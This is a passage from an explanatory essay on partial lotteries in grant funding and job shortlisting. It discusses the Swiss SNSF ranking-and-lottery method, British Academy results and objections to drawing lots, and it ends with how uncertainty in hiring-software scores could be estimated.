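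The model gives each proposal a posterior distribution of quality. A computer draws one possible quality for every proposal, ranks the proposals, and repeats this thousands of times. Thompson sampling would use one of these rankings as the result. The Swiss method uses all of them to find out which places each proposal could plausibly hold. A proposal's average place is its expected rank:

$$\text{ER}_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} P(\theta_i < \theta_k)$$

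Suppose a panel has four proposals, A to D, and can fund two. Its estimates of their quality have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Proposal B has a 92% chance of being worse than A, a 36% chance of being worse than C and a 2% chance of being worse than D, so its expected rank is 1 + 0.92 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 2.30.

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | Middle half of its possible ranks | Result |
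|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.12 | 1 | Grant |
| B | 4.6 | 2.30 | 2 to 3 | Lottery |
| C | 4.5 | 2.64 | 2 to 3 | Lottery |
| D | 4.0 | 3.94 | 4 | Rejection |

The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers, here B's 2.30. A proposal gets a grant if its whole range of ranks is better than the line, and the panel rejects it if the whole range is worse. Proposals whose ranges include the line go into a lottery, unless there is enough money for all of them. A lottery between B and C therefore decides the second grant.

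The range covers only the middle 50% of a proposal's possible ranks. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice, made to keep the lottery small because lotteries are controversial. As a result, a proposal with nearly a 25% chance of belonging above the line can be rejected without entering the draw. The lottery also ignores differences between the proposals in it. According to the model, B has a 64% chance of truly being among the best two and C has a 37% chance. Full φ-fairness would require their chances of selection to match these figures, but each has a 50% chance in the draw.

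### How often the Swiss draw lots

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five panels' votes on proposals from the foundation's February 2020 call for applications. On the medicine panel, 17 members had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method gave grants to the best five, rejected the worst five and chose two of the remaining four by lot. Three of the five panels needed no lottery, and only eight of the 79 proposals that the panels discussed entered one.

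Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to 353 larger project proposals from the same year. It selected 99 (28.0%) outright and put 13 (3.7%) into a lottery for seven grants. The first real draw for such projects took place in March 2021 and decided the outcome of 9 of 278 proposals.

The method ranks proposals only slightly more accurately than simple averages do. In a simulation with 50 proposals whose true order the researchers knew, its typical error was about 1.9 places, compared with 2.1 for averages. Its main advantage is that it shows when the votes are not enough to rank one proposal above another.

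The lottery can also produce abrupt changes in a proposal's chances. In the reproduction by Goldberg and colleagues, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because the extra grant moved the funding line and more proposals then entered the draw. Using review scores from two computer science conferences, Goldberg and colleagues later found that changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under the Swiss rule. Their Clipped Linear Lottery avoids such jumps by raising chances gradually with the score.

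The SNSF now uses the ranking, with a nine-point scale, in all its schemes. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) draws on a survey of applicants, reviewers and panel members and an analysis of 3,137 proposals. Panel members worried that scores bunched near the top of the scale would send too many proposals into the lottery. CultureBase found this worry largely unfounded and advised the SNSF to explain the procedure better. Members of the SNSF's Research Council, which sets the funding line, were the most sceptical about the reforms overall.

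### Lotteries among everyone who passes

Most other funders that use lotteries reject the weak applications and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy has done this since 2022 for small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applications pass the quality check. In the 2025–26 round, 19% of more than 1,200 applications succeeded. If about 60% passed the check in that round too, each application in the draw had roughly a one in three chance.

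This design saves more work than the Swiss one, since nobody has to rank the applications that pass. But an outstanding application has the same chance as one that barely passed, so a clearly weaker application can win while a clearly stronger one loses. That can't happen under the Swiss rule, because any two ranges that include the same line also overlap each other.

The number of applicants rose by about 70% after the change. The share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Black researchers' share of applications rose from 3% to 4%, and their share of awards from 2% to 3%. If Asian researchers had kept their earlier ratio of awards to applications, their share of awards would have reached about 16%, so most of the rise came from the change in who applied. A fair draw gives every application in it the same chance,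 so the remaining gap between 19% and 17% must come from the quality check or from chance. The trial had no control group, so some of these increases might have happened without it.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany reports that women submitted one in six of its approved proposals before it introduced a partial lottery in 2017, and one in four afterwards, which matched their overall participation.

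Another German programme held the lottery first and let reviewers assess only the winners. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the whole process cost 68% less than ordinary review. About half of the applicants preferred it. The saving is large because the losers' proposals are not reviewed, but the lottery is as likely to eliminate strong proposals as weak ones.

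### What lots could do for job applicants

The Swiss rule would suit shortlisting for jobs. An employer would invite the clearly strongest applicants, reject the clearly weakest, and draw lots among those whose scores are too uncertain to rank them. Ida and Jonas, with scores of 0.70 and 0.72, would have equal chances of an interview instead of 0% and 100%.

Jain and colleagues, building on Broome's idea of claims, regard a chance in a lottery as a "surrogate satisfaction" for someone who doesn't get the good itself. In one of their simulations, employers gave half their places to the strongest candidates and filled the other half by lottery from the next strongest, with two people in the draw for each place. Expected quality fell by about 2%, and when there were more than two employers, the number of people whom every employer rejected fell by more than 20%.

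The earlier shortlist of 50 from 1,000 applicants gives a similar result. If the employer invites the top 30 by score and draws the other 20 by lot from places 31 to 70, the average merit of the shortlist falls from 1.85 to 1.81 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.65 under Thompson sampling. With one employer, the strong applicant with a merit of 2.0 misses the shortlist 41% of the time instead of 37%. But if ten employers use the same score and each holds its own draw, she misses all ten shortlists only 24% of the time, against 37% when they all sort by score. Thompson sampling would reduce this to 9%, but it would lower average merit much more.

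### Objections to a draw

A coin toss gives Jonas and Ida the same chance of an interview, but if Jonas wins, Ida gets nothing, even though she may be just as good. Judged only by results, a draw for a single vacancy improves little. Sorting by score also leaves one of them with nothing, however, and gives that person no chance beforehand. The draw helps Ida more in the long run, when she applies to several employers that hold separate draws.

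Jain and colleagues discuss the philosopher Brad Hooker's related objection that a weighted lottery could let someone with a very weak claim beat someone with a very strong one. This is a good reason to limit the draw to people near the cut-off, but not a reason to avoid drawing lots between Ida and Jonas.

Nobody can tell from one result whether a draw was honest, because a manager could have repeated it until a favourite won. If an employer rigged its draws so that favourites won 60% of the time instead of 50%, an auditor would need about 190 draws to have a good chance of detecting it. The remedy is a visible procedure. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, staff put the proposals' numbers into opaque capsules, draw them from a clear bowl and film the process. Letters to applicants say when lots decided the result. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that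 random decisions must be transparent and credible, and the foundation says its procedure meets the court's conditions. An employer could fix the list and the odds, then ask an outside body to draw a random number.

Surveys of researchers give fairly encouraging evidence that applicants would accept a lottery. Wang cites one in which applicants to a New Zealand scheme favoured random selection by about two to one, and another in which scientists rejected pure lotteries but accepted lotteries held after reviewers had removed the weak proposals. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that, according to the British Academy's head, rejected applicants accept the results more readily than before. It is easier to hear that one was unlucky than that one was not good enough. But most of these researchers already had some experience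 of how unpredictable peer review is, and none of the surveys asked job applicants, who may react differently to losing an interview by lot.

The loss of quality is a more serious problem for employers. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected, and compared rules for choosing a few more to accept. At every number of extra places tested, continuing down the list of average scores picked papers that were later cited more often than a lottery's picks, so the scores still contained information below the acceptance line. This is weaker evidence against partial lotteries than it appears, because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while the Swiss one draws only from proposals next to the funding line, where scores are least informative. Also, when extra money let an American health institute fund 165 projects below its usual line, their citations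 per dollar did not differ clearly from those of 458 projects above it. The calculation for the shortlist of 50 also suggests a small loss, but an employer that distrusts its scores can't calculate the loss exactly.

Instead of drawing lots, an employer could find out more about the applicants, but more of the same kind of assessment helps little when candidates are close. If Ida's and Jonas's true merits differed by 0.02 and each assessment had an error of 0.05, an employer would need about 34 independent assessments of each to cut the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%. Heyard and colleagues cite a calculation that panels would need 100 reviewers or more per proposal to detect small differences reliably, and a Finnish study in which discussion did not make two panels agree more often.

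A different kind of assessment can help much more, as the AI interviews in *Better Together* did. This is why lots make more sense for choosing whom to interview than for choosing whom to hire. A wrong choice of interviewee takes up about an hour of the employer's time, and the interview itself produces new evidence. By the time of a job offer, the employer knows far more about a few finalists, and its choice will affect it for years. If it still can't separate two finalists, which should happen less often, a draw does no more harm than an arbitrary preference.

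### Human votes and software scores

The Swiss panel scores come from people who read the proposals and vote separately, so their disagreement gives the model a direct measure of uncertainty. Hiring software usually produces one score per applicant, and running the software again on the same résumé reveals only part of the error.

A developer can imitate a panel by training several versions of a model. Jain and colleagues did this with Swiss records of unemployed people, for an imagined programme with places for the quarter most likely to be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions on random samples of the data. People whom every version put in the top quarter got a place, and a lottery filled the remaining places, weighted by how many versions had put each person in the top quarter. With random forests, the lottery filled 32% of the places, and the share of places that went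 to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

The size of the lottery, however, depended heavily on the method. The lottery filled 14% of the places when the method was logistic regression and 74% when it was decision trees, although the people and records were the same. Decision trees change a lot when the data change, so their versions disagreed more. Disagreement between versions measures how unstable a method is, which may have little to do with how wrong it is about a particular person.

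Versions trained on the same labels also share those labels' errors. If past recruiters undervalued accountants who had been teachers, all 11 versions may agree that Ida belongs far below the line, and she never enters the draw. Panel members who share a prejudice produce the same false agreement, and correcting for each member's strictness doesn't remove it. Funders may soon face both shared model errors and shared prejudices. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, lists eight measures the public funder UK Research and Innovation plans to use to handle its growing number of applications. They include AI-assisted assessment, with people still making the decisions, but no lottery. To find errors that all its scores share, an employer or funder has to look at some people from well below the line and record how they do.
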